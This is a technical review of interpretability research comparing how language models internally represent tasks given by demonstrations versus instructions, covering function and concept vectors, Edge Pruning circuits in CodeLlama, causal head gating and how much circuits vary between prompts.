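Opiełka and colleagues applied this method to 1,050 prompts, 50 for each combination of relation and format. They summed the outputs of the top-scoring heads to get the concept vector. For comparison, they built function vectors from the heads with the largest average causal effect across all the formats.

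In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, function vectors group by question type. Vectors from the same question type have an average similarity of 0.90, even when the relations differ, but vectors for the same relation are nearly orthogonal across open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Concept vectors group mainly by relation, although format still affects them somewhat.

The two methods select almost entirely different heads. Their top-ten lists share no heads in three of the models and one head in the fourth. In the larger Llama, which has 5,120 heads, their top-hundred lists share only six, and chance alone would give about two.

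The function vectors still grouped by question type when the multiple-choice prompts asked for the word itself instead of a letter, so the use of letter answers alone doesn't explain the grouping. Opiełka and colleagues also examined three heads that ranked among the ten most important for every format. The outputs of these heads distinguished the relations within multiple-choice prompts, but were nearly orthogonal to their outputs for the same relations in open-ended prompts.

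Vectors that are nearly orthogonal may still have the same effect if they share a small component that later layers respond to while ignoring the rest. Near-orthogonality is therefore weak evidence that the model treats the vectors differently. Opiełka and colleagues took the output of single heads from multiple-choice prompts and inserted it into corrupted open-ended prompts in English. The best head raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 23 percentage points. In the opposite direction, the best head raised it by only 2 points. In all six combinations of formats, the heads with the largest effect included function vector heads and no concept vector heads.

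### What concept vectors can and cannot do

Opiełka and colleagues also tested whether the vectors can change what the model does. They wrote prompts with three pairs of antonyms, then two translations from English into French, then a query such as "salty". Without intervention, the larger Llama most often began the French translation, and gave the antonym "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The researchers then added an antonym vector from each format. The table shows which token gained the most probability, in percentage points:

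| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended, French | "su", the start of a French word for "sweet" (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple-choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vectors carried over the format of the prompts they came from. The French one steered the model towards a French antonym, and the multiple-choice one towards the bracket that opens an answer such as "(d)". The concept vectors steered it towards the English antonym in all three cases. In another test, where the antonyms were Spanish, concept vectors from English prompts made the model more likely to give a Spanish antonym. Apparently, the concept vectors conveyed the relation and the prompt determined the language.

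This example favors concept vectors. Across relations, function vectors usually had the larger effect when they came from the same format as the prompt, while concept vectors had smaller effects that varied less with the format. Concept vectors had almost no effect on queries without examples.

Opiełka and colleagues infer that function vectors can start a task, whereas concept vectors can only strengthen one that the prompt already contains. They suggest that the concept heads might detect the relation while the function vector heads act on it, or that the concept heads might belong to a backup circuit that the model doesn't need for ordinary prompts. Either way, a model can represent a relation similarly across several prompt formats without relying on that representation to produce its answer.

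### How examples rearrange the input

Some studies compare how all the representations in a layer are arranged, rather than examining individual attention heads. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) had base models sort sentences into five emotions. Each prompt presented the sentence with an instruction listing the emotions, with 1 to 40 demonstrations and no instruction, or alone in the same layout. They then measured how easily a simple classifier could tell the emotions apart from each layer's representations.

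Their measure is called manifold capacity. It involves projecting the representations onto a random set of $D$ dimensions and checking whether a flat boundary still separates one emotion from the others. With few dimensions this usually fails, and with many it usually succeeds. If $D^*$ is the number at which failure turns into success, and $P$ is the number of classes, the capacity is

$$\alpha = \frac{P}{D^*}$$

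If five emotions need 20 dimensions, the capacity is 0.25. If a prompt rearranges the representations so that 10 dimensions are enough, the capacity rises to 0.5.

Kirsanov and colleagues measured capacity in the sentence's representation, averaged over its tokens, and in the last token of the prompt. In the sentence, demonstrations made the emotions much easier to separate in the early and middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, while instructions changed little. At the last token, instructions increased capacity and demonstrations increased it further. The researchers conclude that instructions mainly affect how the model prepares information for its output, while demonstrations also change how it processes the sentence.

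This is evidence that the styles differ, but the difference may have little to do with the task. Capacity at the sentence was about the same whether the labels in the demonstrations were correct, arbitrary letters or consistently swapped. Demonstrations of another task, such as sorting the sentences by topic, also made the emotions easier to separate, though by less. Much of the change could come from reading similar sentences first. A prompt with an instruction and several unlabelled sentences would help test this.

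Higher capacity also didn't guarantee better answers. Instructions gave higher accuracy than five or fewer demonstrations, even though the demonstrations produced higher capacity at the last token. Accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% across different sets of five examples, while capacity stayed almost the same. The information was available in each case, but the model didn't use it well in the final conversion into tokens. A simpler explanation for some of the low scores is that a prompt with fewer than five examples can't show all five labels.

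*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) reports a larger effect of instructions. In three language models and three vision-language models, changing the instruction rearranged the representations of the text or image that followed to reflect the requested task. Shifting every representation by the same vector reproduced part of this rearrangement, as did rotating them all, but only an affine transformation, which can also stretch the space and mix its dimensions, came close to reproducing the full effect.

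The two results don't necessarily conflict, since they come from different measures and models. The second is also relevant to function vectors. Adding a fixed vector shifts every representation by the same amount, which is the simplest of these operations. If an instruction does more than that, comparing function vectors will miss part of its effect.

### One task vector from text, images and instructions

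Luo and colleagues compared whole task vectors instead of heads. They took the vectors from written examples, instructions and image examples, and tested all of them on new images. Their six tasks included naming a country's capital from its flag.

In the model Idefics2, a vector from a short instruction worked about as well as one from five written examples. Averaging the two raised accuracy by 18% over the examples alone. Luo and colleagues suggest that the instruction defines the task more generally, while the examples show what the answer should look like. If so, the two vectors share the main signal but aren't identical.

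The vectors also developed similarly across the layers. For both written and image examples, the logit lens showed only the prompt's punctuation in roughly the first half of the layers, words for the task in the next 40%, and the answer in the last 10%. For the capitals task, the middle-layer vectors decoded to "headquarters" and "cities" with both kinds of example, and the instruction vector also decoded to "city" and "cities". In a plot of the middle-layer vectors, most tasks formed separate groups, with written and image examples mixed within each group.

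A model may not make good use of a task representation on its own, even when inserting it as a vector works. When Luo and colleagues put written examples before an image in an ordinary prompt, Idefics2 answered 18% of the queries correctly. When they instead inserted the task vector from written examples, it answered 51% correctly. The examples had evidently produced a usable representation of the task, but the model didn't apply it well to the image.

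*Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (Wang and Li, 2026) reports a similar but more general weakness. Models did about as well with images as with text when the prompt had no examples, but much worse with images when it had some. The paper attributes this partly to models not reliably transferring the task from the examples to the query. So a model can have a shared task vector and still perform very differently depending on the kind of prompt.

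### How high and low overlap can both be right

The results about heads look hardest to reconcile because they come from the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The prompt styles share 73% of its lexical task heads but only 4 of its top 20 function vector heads.

These figures measure different things. Yang and colleagues require a head to produce a word for the task, so every head on both lists has similar content in both styles by definition. They set no limit on the number of heads and count weak and strong heads equally. Davidson and colleagues limit each list to twenty heads, so a head that writes "opposite" strongly after examples but weakly after an instruction could easily be missing from one of them.

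The methods also treat specialised heads differently. Yang and colleagues identify lexical task heads separately for each task, while the function vector method selects heads by their average effect across all tasks. A head that only helps with translation into French can be a lexical task head for that task, but its average effect over dozens of tasks would be small.

The causal ranking may also miss heads that convey only the kind of answer, such as "cities", because a few-shot prompt with shuffled capitals still provides this information. This could partly explain why lexical task heads and function vector heads are mostly different. The explanation doesn't apply to antonyms, because shuffling the answers destroys the relation that "opposite" describes.

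Translating attention heads into words can miss information that the model uses. In Luo and colleagues' study, the instruction vector for currencies doesn't translate to any word for money. The model still produced the right currency for 22% of the images when given this vector, compared with none when it had no information about the task.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) shows how common such a mismatch can be. Nadaf transferred function vectors between differently worded templates in six models and 12 tasks. The vectors often made the model give the right answer even though the logit lens couldn't find that answer in any intermediate layer. Nadaf looked for the answer rather than the name of the task, so his result doesn't directly show that Yang and colleagues missed any heads. But it does make it likely that some heads carry the task in a form that doesn't translate into words.

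*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) selects heads another way, separating those that help to recognise a task from those that help to learn its mapping. The recognition heads attend more to the labels in the demonstrations, and the learning heads attend more to the query. A zero-shot prompt has a query but no demonstration labels, so the two styles should differ in what the recognition heads can attend to.

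Both findings can therefore be true of one model. Different function vector heads may extract the task from examples and from an instruction, while lexical task heads produce a similar description of it in both cases. Nobody has yet shown that the lexical task heads depend on the function vector heads. A direct test would remove the main function vector heads for each prompt style and measure whether the lexical task heads still produce the same words.

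## Circuits extracted from each prompt and tested on the other

Cross-evaluation tests whether a circuit extracted with one prompt style also works on the other. It is a more direct test than comparing lists of attention heads, which doesn't show whether the rest of the computation is the same. Researchers extract a circuit with few-shot prompts, run it on instruction prompts with everything outside the circuit ablated, and then do the reverse. If the few-shot circuit still gives the right answers, its connections are enough for both styles. Bhaskar and colleagues did this in CodeLlama-13B, using a method they call Edge Pruning.

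### How Edge Pruning works

A circuit search must decide which edges to keep, and CodeLlama-13B has 3,872,820 of them. ACDC, an earlier method, removes edges one at a time and checks the effect of each removal. It took over five hours on GPT-2 small with 200 prompts, so it isn't practical for a model a hundred times larger. Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep all at once, and took 46 minutes on the same GPT-2 small test.

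It gives each edge a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that controls what passes along the edge. The output of component $i$ becomes

$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j<i} \big[\, z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \,\big]\Big)$$

where $f_i$ is the component's usual computation, $y_j$ is the output of an earlier component on the real prompt, and $\tilde{y}_j$ is the output of the same component on a corrupted prompt. If the mask $z_{ji}$ is 1, the edge works normally. If it is 0, the edge carries the value from the corrupted prompt. The search has four steps:

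1. The researchers freeze the model's weights, so that only the masks can change.
2. They run the model on a corrupted prompt and save the outputs, then run it on the real prompt with the mixture above.
3. They adjust the masks to bring the next-token probabilities closer to those of the full model. Meanwhile, a penalty closes a growing share of the edges.
4. They round every mask to 0 or 1. The edges with a mask of 1 form the circuit.

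In symbols, the search looks for the circuit $C$ that solves

$$\min_{C}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde{x})}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_G(y \mid x)\,\big\|\, p_C(y \mid x, \tilde{x})\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1 - \frac{|C|}{|G|} \ge c$$

Here $x$ is the real prompt, $\tilde{x}$ the corrupted one, $G$ the full model, and $c$ the share of edges that the circuit must leave out. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the circuit's probabilities are from the model's. The correct answer doesn't appear in the formula, so a good circuit should also reproduce the model's mistakes.

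Bhaskar and colleagues tried the method on two tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. It recovered both circuits exactly, which is some evidence that it finds real structure.

### Two circuits for Boolean expressions

Bhaskar and colleagues had the instruction-tuned version of CodeLlama-13B work out whether expressions such as "((not not True) and False) or True" are true or false. They generated thousands of these expressions, each with three to six occurrences of "True" or "False". The instruction prompt asked the model to evaluate the expression. The few-shot prompt had three solved expressions and no instruction.

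The researchers extracted one circuit with each kind of prompt. They then tested both circuits, and the edges common to both, on both kinds of prompt. "Agreement" is the share of prompts on which a circuit gave the same answer as the full model.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, few-shot | Agreement, instruction | Agreement, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
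| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| Few-shot circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| Shared edges only | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

With less than 0.04% of the model's edges, each circuit does nearly as well as the full model on the kind of prompt it was extracted from, and fairly well on the other kind. Bhaskar and colleagues infer that the same mechanism explains a large part of the performance in both settings, but that additional components are needed to explain it fully.

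Raw accuracy makes the transfer look better than it is, because guessing would get about half the answers right. The paper doesn't give the balance of true and false expressions, but 50% is a reasonable assumption. Swapping "True" with "False" and "and" with "or" throughout an expression always reverses its value, so a generator that chooses these words evenly will produce equal numbers of each. The share of above-chance accuracy that a circuit keeps is then

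$$\frac{\text{circuit's accuracy} - 50}{\text{full model's accuracy} - 50}$$

| Circuit | Kept on instruction prompts | Kept on few-shot prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction circuit | 91% | 62% |
| Few-shot circuit | 80% | 95% |
| Shared edges only | 70% | 46% |

The few-shot circuit keeps about 80% of the model's above-chance accuracy on instruction prompts, and the instruction circuit keeps about 60% on few-shot prompts. If 60% of the expressions had the same answer, these figures would fall to 72% and 50%.

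Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. Every percentage in the results is a multiple of 0.25, which suggests that the test used about 400 of the 3,070 prompts in the test set. With 400 prompts, each accuracy could be off by about 4 points either way, so the 80% could easily be 70% or 90%.

The transfer is still well above chance, and general-purpose machinery couldn't produce it. Because the corrupted prompt has a different answer, the information that makes the answer right has to pass through the edges in the circuit. But some expressions are easy to evaluate. For example, any expression that ends in "or True" outside all brackets is true, whatever comes before it. The shared edges might implement a few shortcuts like this one, while harder expressions depend on edges that differ between the styles. Measuring accuracy at each level of difficulty would help to settle this.

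### Why the few-shot circuit transfers better

The asymmetry may arise because the few-shot circuit has 41% more edges, or it may arise because the model does better on few-shot prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared a copying task with a shorter version. The circuit from the version with higher accuracy transferred better, even though that circuit was slightly smaller.

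The accuracy figures also show what happens when the edges found with only one style are missing. Going from a full circuit to the shared edges removes exactly those edges:

| Edges removed | Accuracy lost on instruction prompts | Accuracy lost on few-shot prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 811 found only with few-shot prompts | 3.25 points | 19.00 points |
| 388 found only with instruction prompts | 6.75 points | 6.25 points |

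The edges found only with few-shot prompts matter much more for few-shot prompts than for instruction prompts. The edges found only with instructions help both styles about equally, so they don't seem to be specific to instructions. The few-shot search may have left them out because other edges did the same job. On these numbers, few-shot prompts can use nearly all the edges that instruction prompts need, but they also need some others.

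A few-shot prompt contains four expressions, and the model has to evaluate only the last. Some of the extra edges might keep the values in the demonstrations from interfering. Bhaskar and colleagues looked at one small part of the few-shot circuit, where a head in layer 8 attends from an operator such as "and" to the token before it. A head in layer 10 then attends from the next value to that operator and reads what the earlier head wrote there. The two heads could compute the value of "True and False" in two steps, and both prompt styles require this computation. The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis and did not test it with interventions.

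### How much overlap to expect

The 653 shared edges make up 62.7% of the instruction circuit and 44.6% of the few-shot circuit. Two random sets of edges of these sizes would share less than one edge on average, but exceeding that baseline is easy because most edges in a large model contribute nothing to any given task.

Knowing how much two circuits for the same prompts differ would be more informative. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small with 12 random seeds for each of three tasks. They divided the number of edges that two circuits share by the number that appear in either, and usually got 0.5 to 0.7. The same measure for the two CodeLlama circuits is 0.35, which suggests that the prompt style makes some difference beyond the randomness of the search. However, the models, tasks and circuit sizes are different, and the researchers ran the search only once for each style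 in CodeLlama. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 high-end processors.

Unrelated tasks can also have similar circuits. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of whole attention heads and MLP layers for six tasks, including Boolean logic and addition. With one common search method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. Most of the shared components were MLP layers that every task needs.

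Circuits made of edges tend to overlap less. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that different tasks share considerably more components than edges. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) used a modified version of Edge Pruning and found no common edges between the circuits that a small model used to predict two consecutive items in a series. By contrast, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) found that base models and their instruction-tuned versions shared 64–66% of their highest-ranked edges. An overlap of 62.7% is therefore not guaranteed, but it is not unusual either. The CodeLlama study would be more convincing if it included a circuit from another true-or-false task as a control.

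Testing each circuit on the other prompt gives stronger evidence than counting the components the two circuits share. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes a circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in a known circuit for the same task but had a faithfulness of zero.

### What the corrupted prompt hides

Like activation patching, a circuit search only detects what differs between the real prompt and the corrupted one. The toy model for capitals shows how much this matters. In it, head D reads the task from demonstrations, head W reads it from an instruction, head S copies the country, and MLP layer M combines country and task. An ideal search would return these circuits:

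| What the corrupted prompt changes | Few-shot circuit | Instruction circuit | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country | S, M | S, M | Everything |
| The relation, such as capital to currency | D, M | W, M | M |
| Both | D, S, M | W, S, M | S and M |

The model works the same way in every row. If only the country changes, D and W still signal "capital" in the corrupted run, so the search can discard them without loss. The two circuits then look identical, even though the model uses different heads to identify the task in each prompt.

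The CodeLlama experiment probably resembles the first row. As a rule, Bhaskar and colleagues corrupt a prompt by making a small change that gives a different answer, and in the prompts they print, the final expression is the test item. If the corrupted prompt keeps the instruction or the demonstrations, every removed edge still carries the information that the task is to evaluate a Boolean expression. The same applies in cross-evaluation, because when the few-shot circuit runs on an instruction prompt, the missing edges carry values from another instruction prompt.

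The study is therefore mainly evidence about task execution. It suggests that CodeLlama evaluates the expression in largely the same way in both cases, but reveals little about how the model recognises what to do with the expression. Davidson and colleagues used corrupted prompts that did change the information about the task, so it is not surprising that they found less in common.

This also affects how to interpret the 811 edges found only with few-shot prompts. If the demonstrations are the same in both runs, those edges can't be the ones used to infer the task from the demonstrations. They are more likely to be alternative routes, or to handle the longer prompt and its layout. The layout differs slightly because only the few-shot prompts put "is" after every expression.

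### Other circuits with and without demonstrations

Nobody seems to have directly replicated the CodeLlama comparison in a newer model or on another task. The closest counterpart is a study of factual recall in GPT-2 and TinyLlama by Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*. They took sentences that a model completed wrongly on their own but correctly after a demonstration, such as "The comparative form of small is smaller", and extracted one circuit with the demonstration and one without it.

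Several attention heads appeared only in the circuit extracted from the prompt with the demonstration. They mostly attended to the demonstration and behaved like induction heads. Removing them lowered performance by 12 to 34 points on five kinds of knowledge, while removing random heads lowered it by no more than 7.5 points.

Yao and colleagues ablated edges by setting them to zero, which may explain why this looks like the opposite of the CodeLlama result. A zeroed edge doesn't carry the task over from another prompt, so the circuit has to include the heads that read the task from a demonstration. They also didn't run either circuit on the other kind of prompt, so their results don't show how much the two circuits have in common.

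The choice of sentences is a bigger problem, because the model failed on all of them without the demonstration. The comparison is therefore between a failure and a success as well as between two prompts. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difference between failure and success can matter a lot. The study compared problems in digits ("44 + 22 =") with the same problems in English, Spanish and Italian words. Every prompt had one demonstration, so the study varied the format but not the number of examples.

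The 13 models typically got 87% of the problems right in digits, 36% in English, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian. For each format, the researchers took the 1% of units inside the MLP layers with the strongest estimated effect. English shared the most units with digits, though only about a quarter, followed by Spanish and then Italian, the same order as for accuracy. Within a format, the models also tended to get a problem right when it engaged the units for digits more strongly, and almost always got it wrong when it barely engaged them.

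Circuits can therefore differ because the model fails on one of the prompts, regardless of any other effect of the format. Yao and colleagues' selection makes the performance gap between the two prompts as large as possible. In the CodeLlama study the gap is small (82% against 89%).

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) controlled the wording better by starting every multiple-choice prompt with the same instruction, followed by either no examples or three. They made a second version of each prompt with the right answer at a different letter, patched the residual stream at the last position between the two versions, and looked for the layers where this changed the model's choice. These layers were similar across datasets but differed between the zero-shot and three-shot prompts.

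So adding examples can change the layer at which the model selects a letter, even when the instruction stays the same. But a shift of a layer or two might only mean the same heads contribute in different proportions. Wiegreffe and colleagues did not test whether the heads that matter in one case are enough in the other.

### Switching off one prompt style

Cross-evaluation tests whether one circuit is enough for both styles. The causal head gating of Nam and colleagues tests instead whether researchers can disable one style without harming the other. The gates $g$, one number between 0 and 1 for each attention head, minimise

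$$\mathcal{L}(g) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, g) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma^{-1}(g_{\ell h})$$

The first term is small when the model gives a high probability to the correct text $y$ after the prompt $x$. The second term slightly pushes the gate of each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$ open or closed. The function $\sigma^{-1}$ increases with the gate's value, so a positive $\lambda$ pushes gates open and a negative $\lambda$ pushes them closed. Without this term, an open gate could mean either that the head is useful or that it makes no difference.

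The method classifies heads by how their gates respond to pressure to open or close. The gates of helpful heads stay open under either pressure, those of harmful heads stay closed under either, and those of irrelevant heads open or close according to the pressure. Nam and colleagues fit all the gates together, so a head's score depends on which other heads are active.

In the contrastive version, a single set of gates has to keep performance on one set of prompts, $R$, and destroy it on another, $F$:

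$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}(g) = \mathcal{L}(g;\, R) - \mathcal{L}(g;\, F)$$

The pressure on the gates is the same in both terms, so it cancels out of this formula. The rest of the formula rewards a high probability of correct answers on $R$ and a low one on $F$.

The experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and six tasks from Todd and colleagues' work on function vectors. The few-shot prompts had ten word pairs. The researchers fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth, so the gates couldn't succeed just by disabling, say, the heads for French. They held out each task in turn, in both directions.

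| Aim of the gates | Plurals, few-shot | Plurals, instruction | Held-out tasks that survived in the style to be kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep few-shot, destroy instruction | 98% → 92% | 98% → 0% | 4 of 6: capitalisation, French translation, past tense, plurals |
| Keep instruction, destroy few-shot | 98% → 0% | 98% → 21% | 3 of 6: capitals, French translation, past tense |

Accuracy in the unwanted style collapsed even on the task that the gates had not been fitted to, so the gates must have affected something shared by prompts of the same style. Accuracy in the other style was preserved in just over half of the cases. It was preserved in both directions only for French translation and the past tense, and in neither direction for antonyms. For plurals, the separation worked well in one direction but mostly failed in the other, where the model lost 77 points in the style it was supposed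 to keep.

The instruction prompts also contained one example, so they would usually be called one-shot. The experiment therefore compares prompts with ten examples to prompts with an instruction and one example, which is not quite a comparison of few-shot and zero-shot prompting. The gates could partly reflect the number of examples or the length of the prompt. It would be easy to repeat the experiment with no examples in the instruction prompts.

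The loss also sets no limit on how far it can push down the probability of correct answers in the unwanted style. The gates might stop the model from inferring the task, but they might equally disrupt its output through some feature of the layout. An accuracy of exactly zero fits either explanation, and looking at the wrong answers would help to tell them apart.

### How both results can be true

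Two circuits can overlap heavily and still be disabled separately. In the toy model, the complete circuit is D, S and M for few-shot prompts and W, S and M for instructions, so the two share two of their three parts. Closing the gate on D makes every few-shot prompt fail without affecting the instruction prompts, and closing the gate on W does the reverse. The two prompt styles would be just as easy to separate if their circuits shared a hundred parts.

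Selective disabling therefore shows that each prompting style depends on some heads that the other doesn't need. It doesn't show how many such heads there are or whether the rest of the computation differs. Overlap measures how much two circuits share but not whether their differences matter, since they can share nearly all their edges and still differ in an essential one.

The CodeLlama results are a mild example of this. The 811 edges found only with few-shot prompts accounted for 19 points on few-shot prompts and about 3 points on instruction prompts, even though the two circuits share hundreds of edges.

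The two methods also examine different parts of the model. Edge Pruning covers the MLP layers, but causal head gating leaves them fully active for both prompt styles. If turning "Egypt" into "Cairo" depends heavily on the MLP layers, both styles could rely on them equally and the gates would not show it. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), a study of why models give an answer when they should decline, also gates the MLP layers. Adding those gates to the contrastive test would let it cover more of task execution.

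Redundancy is a further difficulty. Nam and colleagues found it when they repeated the gating with different random seeds, and its extent depended on the task. Across four Llama models, at most 1.5% of heads were helpful in all ten runs on syntax questions, compared with 18–38% on mathematics. The simple word tasks in the contrastive experiment may be more like syntax, with many interchangeable routes.

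If so, the gates could preserve the model's behavior on instruction prompts by making it use a pathway it doesn't normally use. The separation would exist in the gated model but would not describe how the ordinary model handles the two prompt styles.

For antonyms, disabling one prompting style while keeping the other failed in both directions. It should have worked on every task if the styles differed only in how the model identifies the task. Nam and colleagues suggest that the heads that execute a task may overlap with those that identify it, so that removing the identifying heads also impairs execution. The gates, fitted on only five tasks, may also have closed heads that antonyms needed but those tasks didn't. Fitting the gates on a larger and more varied set of tasks would show whether the failures persist.

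## How much circuits vary between prompts of the same style

The two CodeLlama circuits have an edge overlap of 0.35 (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit). To judge whether this is low, we need to know how much circuits differ between prompts of the same style. If rewording an instruction changes the circuit as much as replacing it with examples does, we can't attribute the difference to the examples.

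### Repeating the same search

Repeating a circuit search with new prompts of the same kind returns a different circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. The model sees five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. They ran the search method ACDC on five Pythia models, using three separate samples of prompts for each condition. Circuits from different samples of the same condition had an average overlap of 0.795 in the smallest model (70 million parameters) and 0.385 in the largest (1.4 billion). But each circuit was about as accurate on another sample as on its own, and the ratio of the two accuracies was between 0.99 and 1.02.

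The search method can matter even more. Li and Subramani compared two fast approximations to activation patching. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, measured in attention heads and MLP layers, while the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Comparing a few-shot circuit from one paper with a zero-shot circuit from another is therefore close to meaningless.

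Some of this noise is avoidable. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) trace part of it to the way a popular method scores edges. Their corrected version finds circuits that agree across samples at least as well as the original method's. *Certified Circuits* describes another remedy, which is to repeat the search on random subsets of the data and leave out components that are not included consistently.

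How much circuits vary may also depend on the prompt style. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, scores each edge by how much worse the output gets without it, and compares two circuits by the rank correlation of their scores. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judged sports statements such as "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown" (false, since he plays soccer). Sun randomly split the statements into five parts and computed a circuit for each. The five circuits agreed more under chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning, than under ordinary three-shot prompting.

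Sun interprets this as preliminary evidence that chain-of-thought makes a model reuse its components. But the parts differ only by chance, so the experiment measures sampling variation, as Sun acknowledges. So a baseline from one prompt style may not hold for another. For example, two few-shot circuits might agree less with each other than two instruction circuits do.

### One sentence in three versions

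The most studied task in circuit research is indirect object identification. The model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes a circuit for this in GPT-2 small, which works roughly as follows:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before.
2. At the end of the prompt, other heads pick up this signal and steer the next group of heads away from "John".
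3. That group, the name movers, attends to the remaining name and copies "Mary" to the output.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this circuit on prompts where its method of discarding repeated names should fail. One prompt adds "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so both names occur twice and discarding repeated names leaves no name to choose. GPT-2 small still favoured "Mary" about 89% of the time. Another version mentions Mary three times. The table shows the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

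| Times "Mary" occurs | Full model | Original circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the full model, which Nainani and colleagues traced to the ablation. In the original task only "John" is repeated, so the circuit has no path from a second "Mary" to the heads that detect repetition. The ablation cuts every path outside the circuit, so the circuit can detect only the repeated "John". It then gives the right answer for a reason that doesn't apply to the full model, where several of these heads attend about equally to both repeated names.

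Transfer would have looked near-perfect if measured only by accuracy. A comparison of few-shot and zero-shot prompts could be misleading in the same way if the ablation removes whatever makes one of the prompts difficult.

Nainani and colleagues then built circuits for the new prompts. These used all 26 heads and all 110 edges of the original, plus 10 or 20 edges from the extra mentions of Mary, so 92% and 85% of their edges came from the original. The reuse was complete partly because the procedure started from the old circuit and restored missing paths, but they also checked the other heads in the model and found none with a large enough effect to add. The new circuits account for only 77–78% of the model's logit difference.

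In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco (2026) traced circuits for individual prompts on a task that requires identifying the right name, and found that the circuits form clusters. The same heads receive systematically different signals in different clusters, which correspond to different ways of identifying the name. When the task was translated into other languages, the models reused components, but the signals were often specific to a language.

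### Variants of a single task

Rai and colleagues tested whether circuits transfer between prompts on a larger scale, using 32 variants of four tasks: indirect object identification, questions about which object is in which box, addition, and continuing a repeated sequence. The variants differ in wording, complexity or vocabulary. For each variant, they extracted a circuit containing 5% of the model's edges and tested it on related variants. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit performed worse than the related variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise would explain.

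| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs, or 32%, transferred in both directions. This total mostly reflects one task, since 101 of the pairs are about boxes. It also counts all failures equally, though some may be small.

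Circuits can also differ a lot between prompts of the same style. With eight objects in eight boxes, a circuit extracted from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. The prompts differ only in which box the question asks about. The model's own accuracy can't easily explain the drop, because it was at least 96% at the three positions the paper reports.

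Rewording the prompt seems to be less disruptive than moving the target, at least for addition. The addition variants include "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" and "How much is 20 plus 40?", and none of the five pairs failed in both directions. However, five pairs in a single model are too few to generalise from.

In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of indirect object identification variants transferred both ways. This result and what Nainani and colleagues found in the same model can both be right, although they sound like opposites and one of the variants even has a second mention of Mary. Two kinds of prompt can use the same heads and still need some connections that the other circuit lacks.

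Wu and colleagues found a sharper divide in how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects, such as when it continues "The book on the table" with "is". They computed a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written from several templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group shared many edges, while circuits from different groups shared almost none. Sampling noise can't produce this pattern. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because there are countless ways to phrase it.

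Difficulty has a similar effect. Sun gave Gemma-2-2B addition problems with one to eight digits in each number, always after three demonstrations, and computed a circuit for each of the 64 combinations. If circuits with a rank correlation of at least 0.6 count as the same, they form about five families, depending mainly on which number is longer. At a threshold of 0.4 there is only one family, and well above 0.6 there are dozens. The number of addition mechanisms therefore depends heavily on the chosen threshold. The families aren't arbitrary, though, because swapping a long and a short number sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 points, even though the sum is the same.

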